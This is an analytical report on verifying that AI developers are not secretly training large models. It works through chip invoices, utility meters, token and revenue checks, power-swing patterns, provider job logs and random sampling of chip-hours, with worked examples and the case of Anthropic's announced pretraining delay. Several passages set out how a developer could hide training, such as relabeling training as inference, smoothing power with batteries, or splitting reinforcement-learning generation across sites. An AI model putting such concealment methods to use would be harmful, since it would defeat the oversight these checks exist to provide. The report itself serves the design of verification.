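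The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separately estimated how much computing capacity China could divert if it and the United States agreed to restrict AI. With a year's preparation, China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A* that quotes the estimate. The same percentages of 20.2 million H100e would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, and even the low end would be enough for the 10^26 FLOP run. However, the estimate is for a government in a future scenario, and a company with outside auditors would probably find it harder to divert as much.

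Rodriguez and Cox report the group's view that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare. If so, the remaining 1% of the end-2025 total would be about 200,000 H100e, enough for 12 clusters of the size needed for the run. This estimate is hard to compare with Epoch AI's warning about small sites, because a data center well below 100 MW can still be large enough to declare.

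### Leads for one company

Undeclared sites are much easier to find when an overseer is checking only one developer, because the developer has to pay for the site and people have to work there. Based on Epoch AI's average costs, a data center with 24.3 MW of IT power would cost about $920 million, including $290 million for the land, building and utility connections. The overseer can look for those payments instead of examining every large building in the country.

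The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes borrowing methods from anti-money-laundering work, known as AML. It suggests watching for new legal entities, leases, equipment imports, building permits, grid requests and job openings. For a single developer, these leads are the most useful:

- **Leases and property.** The overseer lists every building that the developer and its affiliates own or rent, then removes the declared sites and ordinary offices. Data center landlords can also supply lists of their tenants.
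- **Contractors and suppliers.** Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so their suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Builders sometimes publicize their work too. Epoch AI used a contractor's account of its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.
- **Staff.** Payroll records and job advertisements may show technicians working in a town where the developer has declared no data center. Small sites employ fewer people, so this lead gets weaker as the site gets smaller.
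- **Network links.** The developer's telecom companies can list every address they connect. The amount of traffic is less informative, because the heavy traffic during training stays inside the cluster and only modest amounts of data need to enter or leave.

Landlords, contractors and telecom companies keep their own copies of these records, so the overseer may find a site in those copies that insiders left out of the developer's files.

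Most unexplained addresses will turn out to be offices, warehouses or projects the developer has abandoned. The overseer can check each one by asking the utility about peak demand, looking for permits, and buying a recent satellite image. Scher and Thiergart note that an operating data center may stay within a narrow temperature range, so thermal images taken at different times of day may also help. If an address still looks like a data center, the overseer should ask to visit it. The nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and a similar allowance would be enough to visit the few addresses that should remain.

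## Separating training from inference within a known total

Sales records, invoices, power meters and satellite images show how much computing hardware exists and roughly how heavily it is used. Even if an overseer has found every site and counted every chip, these sources don't show whether the chips were used for training or inference. The developer classifies each chip-hour, so it could report the correct total but label a training run as inference.

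In the specimen ledger, the developer declared 18.5 million H100e-hours of inference for customers and 6.0 million of internal inference. If a third of those hours had actually been used to train a model at 35% utilization, the training would have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and every total in the ledger would still match the invoices.

The AI Futures Project favors caps on the computing that companies use for AI R&D (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Enforcing such a cap would require distinguishing computing used for R&D from computing used for inference.

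### How developers divide their computing

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the same split held at the end of the year, about 870,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were used for R&D. The R&D share was higher in 2024, at about $5 billion of a $6.8 billion cloud bill.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 10% of its R&D computing costs, on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI says the same pattern appears at other developers.

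If final runs also took 10% of R&D computing in 2025, about 780,000 H100e were being used for other research at the end of that year. A cluster of 16,700 H100e, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, would be about 2% of that.

An estimate like this could easily count an undeclared model as an experiment. Epoch AI started with reports that broke down OpenAI's total computing expenses, then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. It counted the rest of the R&D spending as something other than final runs, so a full training run for a model that OpenAI never released would have counted as "other research". This is a reasonable way to study spending, but an overseer needs a list of the runs.

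A hidden project may not need to do much research of its own. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. A small group inside the company may already know what worked, so it might need only enough computing power for one final training run.

### Checking inference against the tokens served

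The overseer can check declared inference by estimating how much computing the customers' requests should have needed. Producing or reading one token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, so:

Chip-hours for inference = tokens × 2 × N ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 2 for inference, because it also has to work out how to adjust the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that this extra step, the backward pass, needs about twice as much computation as producing the output.

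If the developer in the specimen served all its customers with its model of 500 billion active parameters, each token would take 10^12 FLOP. At 10% utilization, an H100 would process 198 tokens a second, or about 712,000 an hour. The declared 18.5 million H100e-hours should then have produced about 13 trillion tokens.

If the billing system shows only 10 trillion tokens, the model needed 14.0 million H100e-hours, and 4.5 million are unexplained. The unexplained hours would be enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 35% utilization. But if the chips achieved only 7.6% utilization during inference, the 10 trillion tokens would account for all 18.5 million hours. At 15%, they would account for only half. The overseer can't interpret the token count without a much more precise figure for inference utilization.

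Utilization during inference varies so much partly because reading a prompt and writing an answer use the chip differently. A model can read a long prompt all at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes its answer one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory for each one, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Operators can reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, though each user may then get a slower answer. Developers also save the results of reading prompts that customers send repeatedly, so using those prompts again takes very little computing. The declaration should therefore list new input, saved input and output tokens separately for each model.

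Measuring inference speed would be better than assuming a utilization. The operator could run a typical mix of requests on a known number of chips for an hour while the overseer counts the tokens. The test should use the same response times as the real service, because the developer could otherwise choose a slow setting that produces fewer tokens per chip-hour.

The overseer also relies on the developer's billing system for the token count, but large customers have their own copies of the bills. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 businesses were each spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic. The overseer could ask a random sample of these businesses how many tokens they bought, which would help detect a developer that had invented inference traffic to account for chips it was using for training.

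### Checking inference against revenue

Revenue is easier to find than a token count, and auditors check it. The calculation is:

Average chips for inference = revenue × inference cost per dollar of revenue ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours in the period)

The weak point is the inference cost per dollar of revenue. The table shows how much this ratio has changed at Anthropic. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, and the second row relies on Downing's finding that most of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to R&D.

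| Period | Computing cost | Inference part | Revenue | Inference cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 60 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Less than $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion | Less than 27 cents |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs, according to Tully. An overseer who applied the 2025 ratio of 60 cents of inference per dollar of revenue would have estimated inference alone at $7.0 billion, more than the company spent on all its computing. The overseer would have concluded that inference accounted for every chip, and hidden training would not have shown up in the residual.

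The ratio of revenue to computing cost can change within months. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of computing cost rose from less than 70 cents in the fourth quarter of 2025 to more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices, more efficient software or a smaller share of computing going to R&D could all contribute to such a rise, and the overseer can't tell from revenue and computing cost alone how much each contributed.

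For the first half of 2026, the formula gives an upper limit on inference compute. At 27 cents per dollar of revenue and $1.30 per H100e-hour, inference would have used an average of about 790,000 H100e over 181 days. If the true cost was 20 cents, the average would be about 580,000. The difference is more than 900 million H100e-hours, enough for 23 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Uncertainty about the price Anthropic pays for compute widens the range further.

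This isn't an independent check either, because the limit of 27 cents comes from the company's own division of its expenses. The overseer could instead use token prices to estimate the ratio independently. In the specimen, an H100 that rents for $1.30 an hour and processes 712,000 tokens an hour costs $1.83 per million tokens. If customers paid an average of $7 per million, inference would cost 26 cents per dollar of revenue. This estimate brings back the uncertainty about utilization, but the overseer can measure utilization.

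Revenue is also a better measure of inference for some businesses than for others. A company that charges by the token earns more when its chips do more work, but a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for two questions as for two thousand. OpenAI serves around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, so its revenue is a poor measure of how much inference they use.

### Inference that nobody pays for

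Developers run some inference for their own use, so it produces no revenue and no outside customer can confirm the token count. Their employees use models to write code, plan experiments and analyze results, and teams of AI agents may work for days on a research problem. Developers also use models to generate training data, test new models and check other models' behavior.

They can add up to a lot of computing. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it was monitoring, although the figure varied substantially by workload. If the specimen's developer monitored all its customer inference at that rate, it would need another 3.7 million H100e-hours, more than half of the 6.0 million it declared for all internal inference.

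Developers' internal inference is probably growing as AI does more of their research. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So a large entry for internal inference isn't suspicious in itself, and an overseer can't use last year's entry to predict this year's.

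To check internal inference, the overseer has to use the developer's own logs. These should list tokens by model, team and project, and the totals should match the chip-hours used to serve them. The overseer can then ask the head of each team to confirm its largest projects. If the logs attribute a billion tokens a day to a team whose manager does not recognize the project, someone should explain why. A small group running undeclared inference would need either a team to vouch for it or a way to keep the work out of the logs.

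### Power swings during training

Training and inference also differ in how their power use varies from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. They use less power while they wait for data, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls, often every few seconds.

A cluster's power use can swing widely. If 16,700 H100s all dropped from 1.453 kW each to the assumed idle level of 0.4 kW, the cluster's power use would fall by 17.6 MW. Chips rarely drop that far between steps, but they may when a whole job stops. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sudden changes on the order of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips wait or stop together.

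Inference draws power more smoothly than training because different servers answer different users at different moments. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA (Patel and colleagues, 2023), which found systematic differences between training and inference in Microsoft's cloud. Power on the training clusters could change by more than a third of the supply within two seconds, compared with about a tenth on the inference clusters.

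An overseer would need readings at least several times a second to see the power swings between training steps, but a utility's 15-minute readings might still show interruptions. Meta's run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day, and spent more than 90% of the time training, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average. One faulty chip can stop an entire training job, whereas a service for users would normally lose only the affected server. Repeated short drops in power across a whole hall would therefore suggest that its chips were working on one job.

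Average power is a much weaker sign of whether chips are training or running inference. Latif and colleagues (2025) trained models on a server with eight H100s and measured a peak of 8.4 kW, about 82% of its 10.2 kW rating. Epoch AI assumes 70% for H100s answering chatbot queries. A busy inference service and a training run with some waiting time could easily draw the same average power.

Many small experiments also produce smaller swings than one large run. If 50 equal jobs rise and fall independently, their combined swing is typically about 1 ÷ √50, or 14%, of the swing from a single job on the same chips. This difference helps an overseer tell whether a hall declared for experiments is really running one large job, but it doesn't distinguish experiments from inference very well.

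### The daily rhythm of user traffic

People use AI more during the day than at night, so an inference service tends to draw less power at night. A long training run draws nearly the same power at all hours. The overseer can use this difference to estimate how much of a site's power depends on user traffic.

Suppose the servers at a site use 60 MW in the afternoon and 50 MW at night, when they process half as many tokens. If the power used to process tokens is proportional to their number, it is 20 MW in the afternoon and 10 MW at night. The other 40 MW doesn't change with traffic. If the developer declared 15 MW for training, and the inference servers use 10 MW even when idle, 15 MW of that 40 MW is unexplained. That is enough to run about 10,300 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 162 days.

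The overseer should use hourly token counts from that site and repeat the comparison over several weeks. It should measure power at the IT equipment, because the power used for cooling also varies with the time of day. If the PUE rose from 1.10 at night to 1.20 in the afternoon, the utility's meter would show a rise from 66 to 72 MW even if IT power stayed at 60 MW. Training can also have a slight daily pattern. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

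The load on many honestly declared services varies only a little over the day. A company with users in Asia, Europe and America is busy at all hours, and AI agents keep working while their users sleep. Operators can also use spare capacity at night for experiments or jobs that customers don't need immediately. In the example, the unexplained 15 MW could be agents working around the clock, so the overseer would need the logs before calling it training.

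### Network traffic and chip sensors

A cloud company can also look at how data moves between its servers. Training a large model produces heavy, regular bursts of traffic among thousands of chips. For inference, the operator usually runs many copies of a model, each on one server or a small group of servers. The chips running a copy may exchange a lot of data with each other, but little passes between copies. A traffic map would therefore show one very large group for training and many small groups for inference.

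The amount of data entering and leaving the building is less useful. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the specimen's 13 trillion tokens come to 53 terabytes over the quarter, or less than 7 megabytes a second, which a single ordinary network link could carry. The number of separate connections from customers would be a better sign that the site was serving them.

Sensors in the chips give more detail than power meters or network records. Rahman and Tajdari used sensor readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false alarm rate of about 3%, on machines with at most eight chips. A monitor for a large cluster could combine readings from thousands of chips, which might make a single large job easier to recognize, but this would need testing at that scale.

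The readings also need protection from tampering. When a cloud company rents chips to a developer, it can collect the readings from its own hardware. If the developer operates the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari's method requires chips that prevent the developer from changing or replacing the readings.

### Why the differences are getting smaller

Large power swings can damage equipment and disturb the electricity grid, so operators try to reduce them. Batteries can supply power during the peaks and recharge during the dips, and newer servers have hardware and software that limit sudden changes. The batteries at Colossus 2 are visible in satellite images. At a site with batteries, the utility's meter may show a nearly steady load during training. To detect the swings, the overseer would have to measure power between the batteries and the servers, and the servers may still smooth out some of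 them.

Large synchronized swings in power use suggest training, but a smooth load isn't evidence of inference. Equipment that smooths the load isn't evidence of concealment either.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and it uses the same software, and often the same methods, as serving customers.

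Generating the answers a model trains on can take up most of the chip time. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2 × N FLOP, and training on it takes 6 × N. If generation runs at 10% utilization and training at 35%, generation takes 54% of the chip-hours. If the developer generates four answers for each one it trains on, generation takes 82%. A verifier using a sensor or power meter could correctly classify most of those hours as inference, even though all of them went into training a model.

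A developer could also generate answers for training in one building and update the weights in another. An overseer looking only at the first building would see chips producing text around the clock. The declaration should therefore classify chip-hours by purpose as well as by kind of computation, with a line for generating outputs for training. The developer should be able to match these outputs to a named training run. If it can't, and no customer or employee received them, the overseer doesn't know what they were for.

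### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

A statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a hard test of these methods. On November 30, 2026, he wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to ABC News, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research would continue.

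Anthropic believes an industry-wide pause would need a credible way to show that developers had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown that "predictable, verifiable pacing" was necessary.

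The table compares what an overseer could expect to find if the delay was real with what it could expect if pretraining had secretly gone ahead.

| Record | Delay is real | Pretraining went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and deliveries | No change | No change |
| Cloud invoices | No change, since Anthropic pays for reserved capacity | No change |
| Utility meter readings | Little change if other work fills the chips | Little change |
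| Satellite and thermal images | Cooling equipment running | Cooling equipment running |
| Fast power readings at the site | No large synchronized swings | Large swings, unless equipment smooths them |
| Providers' job and network logs | No pretraining job above the size allowed for research | One or more such jobs |

Most outside records would look alike because Anthropic had plenty of other work for the chips. It was buying expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, so it is unlikely to have left a large cluster idle in November. On the figures above, moving 100 MW of equipment from training to serving customers might reduce the load from 82 MW to 70 MW. A change in the mix of experiments could have a similar effect.

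A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 39,800 H100e for six weeks, or 1.7% of the 2.4 million H100e that Anthropic's third-quarter bill could have paid for. A run ten times as large would need about 17% and would be much easier to find, but only if the overseer knew which site to watch, and Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers in many places.

The logs that Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other providers keep are therefore the best outside evidence. The overseer could ask each provider to list the largest jobs it hosted for Anthropic between November and January, with their start dates, chip counts and network traffic. Where Anthropic controls all the software on the rented machines, the provider may be able to see that 40,000 chips were exchanging data but not what they were computing. Such a job could be reinforcement learning on an existing model, which wouldn't break the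 promise.

Amodei's statement also gives no maximum size for the research that would continue. Anthropic could make the statement checkable by declaring that no pretraining job at any provider would exceed a particular number of FLOP before a particular date. It would have to count related jobs together, since several runs could contribute to the same model. An overseer could then add up the related jobs in the providers' logs and compare the total with the declared limit.

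Proof that no run took place wouldn't show that Anthropic had delayed one. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the announcement, and a reader asked in the comments whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it normally would. Power readings and invoices can't answer that because they contain nothing about the company's plans. The overseer would need schedules, budget approvals or chip reservations, dated before the decision, that showed a run due to start in November.

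People inside the company are in a better position to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could read the old schedules and the current job list, then question the engineers who run the clusters. They could still miss a job that a few of those engineers had left off the list, so it would be worth comparing the list with the providers' logs.

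OpenAI's earlier pause would be even harder to confirm. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened safeguards. If the chips used for that training generated answers for customers instead, much of their work would have looked the same from outside. The clearest sign of the pause would be the absence of weight updates, which would show mainly in the company's own training logs.

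Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts a larger effect from this than from the pretraining delay. Keeping the waiting period throughout the coming acceleration of AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, while the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. During the 14 days, employees may still use the model for other purposes, such as safety testing. A provider's logs could show that the model was running, but to learn what employees were using it for, an overseer would have to read their requests or ask them.

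## Adding the records up, with a worked example

Suppose a developer declares that it used 1 million H100e for a whole year, about as many as Epoch AI estimates Meta Superintelligence Labs had at the end of 2025. That provides 8.76 billion H100e-hours, enough for about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP at 35% utilization. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than 0.5% of this capacity, so an overseer who wants to rule out one such run must account for more than 99.5% of the chip-hours.

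### The declaration

The developer and its contracts are invented, but the chips' speeds and power ratings are Epoch AI's.

| Site | Chips | H100e | H100e-hours | Maximum IT power | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rented | 300,000 H100 | 300,000 | 2,628 million | 436 MW | $3.42 billion in rent |
| B, owned | 200,000 GB200 | 506,000 | 4,433 million | 418 MW | $7.4 billion for the chips |
| C, rented | 296,000 Trainium2 | 194,000 | 1,701 million | 258 MW | $2.07 billion in rent |
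| Total | 796,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,762 million | 1,112 MW | |

The developer divides the hours among workloads as follows, in millions of H100e-hours:

| Use | Site A | Site B | Site C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Experiments and generating training data | 900 | 1,300 | 400 | 2,600 |
| Inference for customers | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
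| Internal inference | 350 | 450 | 150 | 950 |
| Idle or under repair | 278 | 333 | 151 | 762 |
| Total | 2,628 | 4,433 | 1,701 | 8,762 |

The chips were therefore busy for 8.0 billion hours. The developer also declares that busy equipment draws 80% of its rated power on average, that idle equipment draws 30%, and that each site has a PUE of 1.14. If all of this is true, the utilities' meters should show 8,381 GWh for the year.

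### Comparing the declaration with the outside records

The overseer now obtains invoices from the cloud companies and the chip seller, along with the meter readings. The invoices show how many hours of computing were available, and the meter readings give an estimate of how many hours the chips were busy. The last three columns are in millions of H100e-hours.

| Record | What it shows | Converted | Declared | Gap |
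|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoice, Site A | 2,628 million H100-hours | 2,628 available | 2,628 | 0 |
| Seller's invoices, Site B | 203,000 GB200s | 4,499 available | 4,433 | 66 |
| Cloud invoice, Site C | 2,593 million Trainium2-hours | 1,701 available | 1,701 | 0 |
| Meter, Site A | 3,300 GWh | 2,408 busy | 2,350 | 58 |
| Meter, Site B | 3,240 GWh | 4,221 busy | 4,100 | 121 |
| Meter, Site C | 1,950 GWh | 1,556 busy | 1,550 | 6 |

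The three meters show 8,490 GWh, 1.3% more than the declaration predicts. That difference corresponds to 185 million busy H100e-hours, or 2.1% of the developer's capacity. The percentage grows because idle equipment also uses a lot of power. Once the overseer subtracts that power, any error in the total is a larger share of what remains.

The seller's invoices also list 3,000 GB200s that are missing from the declaration. Over a year, those chips could provide 66 million H100e-hours. The overseer shouldn't automatically add this to the 185 million, because the missing chips might be running at Site B and might be why its meter reading is high. The meter reads 57 GWh more than predicted, and the missing chips would use about 50 GWh if they were busy all year. However, a PUE of 1.16 instead of 1.14 would explain the full 57 GWh without any extra chips. Counting the chips at Site B would help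 the overseer choose between these explanations.

The residual is therefore 185 million H100e-hours if the missing chips are at Site B or aren't running, and 251 million if they ran somewhere else. At 35% utilization, that is enough for 4.6 to 6.3 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. These are central estimates, and the error in the meter conversion is larger than the residual.

If the overseer had only the rent total of $5.49 billion and assumed $1.30 per H100e-hour, it would miss 105 million of the 4,329 million hours at the two rented sites. Those missed hours would be enough for 2.6 runs.

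### Combining public estimates

Without invoices or meter readings, the overseer would have to estimate the developer's capacity from published figures. A second estimate can improve on the first, but it helps less if both are likely to be wrong for the same reason.

Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's capacity are a good example. The one based on power has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, and the one based on spending has an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Errors of this kind are usually multiplicative, so it makes sense to measure each interval's width as half the natural logarithm of its upper bound divided by its lower bound. This gives 0.28 for the power estimate and 0.37 for the spending estimate, or roughly plus or minus 28% and 37%. With the best weighting, the width of the combined estimate is:

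Combined width = *a* × *b* × √(1 − *r*²) ÷ √(*a*² + *b*² − 2 × *r* × *a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two widths, and *r* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the errors are unrelated, the combined width is 0.22, or roughly plus or minus 22%. The power estimate gets 64% of the weight because it is narrower. The combined estimate for OpenAI is about 1.70 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million.

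At a correlation of 0.5, the combined width is 27%, only slightly less than that of the power estimate alone. At about 0.75, the spending estimate adds nothing.

Some errors in Epoch AI's two models would clearly affect only one estimate. For example, the power model allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's published figures refer to whole facilities instead of IT equipment, which wouldn't affect an estimate based on spending. A mistake about the mix of chips could affect both estimates, because computing capacity per megawatt and the price per H100e-hour both depend on it. An overseer who assumed the same mix in both calculations should expect combining them to reduce uncertainty less than if their errors were independent.

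The same problem arises when adding up satellite estimates for several sites. Suppose 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power, as in Epoch AI's analysis of its own estimates. If the errors at the invented developer's three sites were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the 90% interval for the total would be about plus or minus 26%. But if the cooling model was wrong in the same way at every site, the errors would not cancel, and the 90% interval would extend to 54% above the estimate.

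### How much work fits in a residual

The table shows what the developer could do with residuals of different sizes. It assumes 35% utilization for training and a residual spread evenly over the year.

| Residual | H100e-hours in a year | 10^26 FLOP runs in a year | Largest run in 100 days | Tokens in a year | Copies of a model running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million | 2.2 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 62 trillion | 40,000 |
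| 5% | 438 million | 10.9 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 310 trillion | 200,000 |
| 20% | 1,752 million | 43.7 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,250 trillion | 790,000 |

A single run that used the whole residual all year would be as large as all the runs in the third column combined, so even a 1% residual could be enough for one run of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could also finish such a run much faster if the unexplained hours were concentrated in part of the year. For example, a 1% residual over the year could be 4% of one quarter and nothing in the other three. The overseer should therefore calculate the balance every quarter, or every month if the meters and invoices allow it.

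The last two columns are for a model with 500 billion active parameters at 10% utilization, which processes 198 tokens a second per H100e. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second. These speeds are calculated rather than measured on a real service, and they could be far off for a particular model. In a calculation of storage costs, Baker and colleagues deliberately assumed 100% utilization and a model with 70 billion parameters. Those assumptions give about 14,000 tokens a second on an H100, about 70 times as many. The number of copies would fall if each also had to read long documents.

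A residual that is small relative to the total could still support a lot of hidden inference. The 10,000 H100e in a 1% residual would take 167 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they could run tens of thousands of copies of an existing model from the first day.

### The same balance with three levels of access

**With only public evidence**, the overseer doesn't know how many chips the developer has. Suppose two public estimates, with ranges as wide as Epoch AI's for OpenAI, combine to give 1 million H100e. If their errors are unrelated, the top of the 90% interval is 1.25 million. The 250,000 H100e above the declared 1 million could supply 2.2 billion H100e-hours a year, enough for 55 runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the upper bound rises to 1.31 million, and the excess is enough for 67 runs. The uncertainty about total capacity is so large that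 a better estimate of the PUE or the training utilization would make little difference.

**With compelled invoices and meter readings**, the number of chips is nearly certain, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much they were used. The table shows how far some plausible errors would change the 8,185 million busy hours calculated from the meters, assuming each error is the same at all three sites.

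| Source of error | Size | Effect on busy H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by a busy chip | 5% | About 650 million |
| PUE | 2% | 270 million |
| Meter | 0.5% | 67 million |
| Power drawn by an idle chip | 10% | 35 million |
| All four, if unrelated | | About 700 million |

The power drawn by a busy chip matters most. With an error of 700 million hours, the meters can't rule out that the chips were busy the entire year. The invoices are more useful for setting a limit, because the declared chips can't have worked more hours than the year contains. At the three sites, the extra work can't exceed the 762 million hours the developer declared idle. The 3,000 missing chips could add 66 million, for a total of 828 million, enough for about 21 runs.

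On-site measurements would greatly reduce the error. If the overseer measured the power draw of busy chips to within 1% and the PUE to within 0.5%, the combined error would fall to about 165 million hours. If the readings still indicated 185 million extra busy hours, the gap would exceed the error, and the developer would have to explain it.

Neither record can reveal mislabeled work. If a tenth of the hours declared as experiments, data generation and internal inference were really undeclared training, those 355 million H100e-hours would be enough for almost nine runs of 10^26 FLOP.

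**With job logs sampled on site**, the overseer can check the labels. It picks a chip and an hour at random, finds the job that the log lists for them, and looks for evidence that the job was what the developer says it was. This could mean reading the code, comparing the provider's network records, or running part of the job again. The chance of missing undeclared work after *n* such checks is:

Chance of missing it = (1 − *f* × *q*)^*n*

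Here *f* is the share of chip-hours with a false label, counted in H100e-hours, and *q* is the chance that a check recognizes a false label. A 10^26 FLOP run takes 0.46% of the developer's hours. If checks always recognize false labels, the overseer needs about 650 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one hour of the run. If they recognize only half of them, it needs about 1,300. It would also need about 1,300 checks, even if they always recognized false labels, to find a run half as large, which is the relevant size under the halved threshold that Baker and colleagues suggest.

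These numbers are small for a company with 8.76 billion chip-hours, so the main uncertainty is how reliable each check is. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest entries, 650 entries would produce six or seven false alarms, compared with about three hours that really belonged to the run. The overseer can tell the two apart by looking at the whole job behind each flagged hour, since a large training run should involve thousands of chips over several weeks.

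The overseer should draw the sample from a list of chips based on invoices and serial numbers, because a job that insiders left out of the log wouldn't appear in a sample of log entries. It should also get a copy of the full log before choosing which entries to inspect, so that nobody can correct only those entries.

The next table uses the limits calculated above to show the largest amount of undeclared work that the overseer might miss at each of the three levels.

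| Access | H100e-hours in a year | 10^26 FLOP runs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | 2,200 million, plus mislabeled work | 55 | Total capacity |
| Invoices and meters | 828 million, plus mislabeled work | 21 | Power per busy chip, and the developer's labels |
| About 650 sampled log entries | 40 million at known sites, plus 66 million on the missing chips | 2.7 | Quality of the checks, and chips missing from the list |

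The missing chips still matter in the last row because the overseer can't sample the logs of equipment it hasn't found. Shavit (2023) similarly argued in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring training, that chips outside the monitoring system set a minimum size for the runs it can reliably detect, however well it monitors the rest.

Shavit proposed sampling chips instead of individual hours. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would check whether those weights came from a declared training run. Inspectors would need to check fewer chips when a hidden run used more of them. If the hidden run used 16,700 of the developer's 796,000 chips, checking the full history of 142 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was involved. If it used only about 4,600 chips for the whole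 year, inspectors would have to check about 520 for the same chance. However, the chips would need secure software to keep these records, and Shavit noted that many chips already sold lacked the security features this requires.

### Proposals for adding up verified work

Researchers use the term compute accounting for this kind of balance, though not always in the same way. Baker and colleagues point out that earlier work used it for estimating how much computing a customer had consumed. In their own version, the overseer also compares that total with the uses it has verified. They describe three ways to do this at a known site with sensors that the overseer trusts:

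- **Assume efficient work.** The overseer counts the hours the chips were active, then works out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken at a high but achievable utilization.
- **Estimate the operations.** It estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use and compares that with the operations the declared jobs required, allowing for a limited amount of recomputation.
- **Match the physical signals.** It accepts an hour as explained if the chip's power use or data traffic looks the way the declared job should look.

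The first method depends on the assumed utilization, and the second on the allowance for recomputation. If the overseer assumed 40% utilization for the invented developer's final training runs instead of the true 35%, 88 million hours of legitimate use would appear unexplained, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

With the second method, if the chips repeated half of the required operations and the overseer allowed no recomputation, nearly 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues say that forbidding recomputation would make training considerably less efficient. They expect this method to work more easily for inference, where chips normally don't repeat operations.

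Converting power to operations is also difficult. The energy an operation takes depends on the kind of arithmetic, the temperature, the chip's clock speed and how often it fetches data from memory. Baker and colleagues think the overseer may be able to make a good estimate for a given workload but not know which workload ran. The developer would then have to show results that fit one of the possibilities. Sensors on individual chips would exclude the power used by fans, other processors and cooling, but a large site would need thousands of them, while a few meters could cover the whole building.

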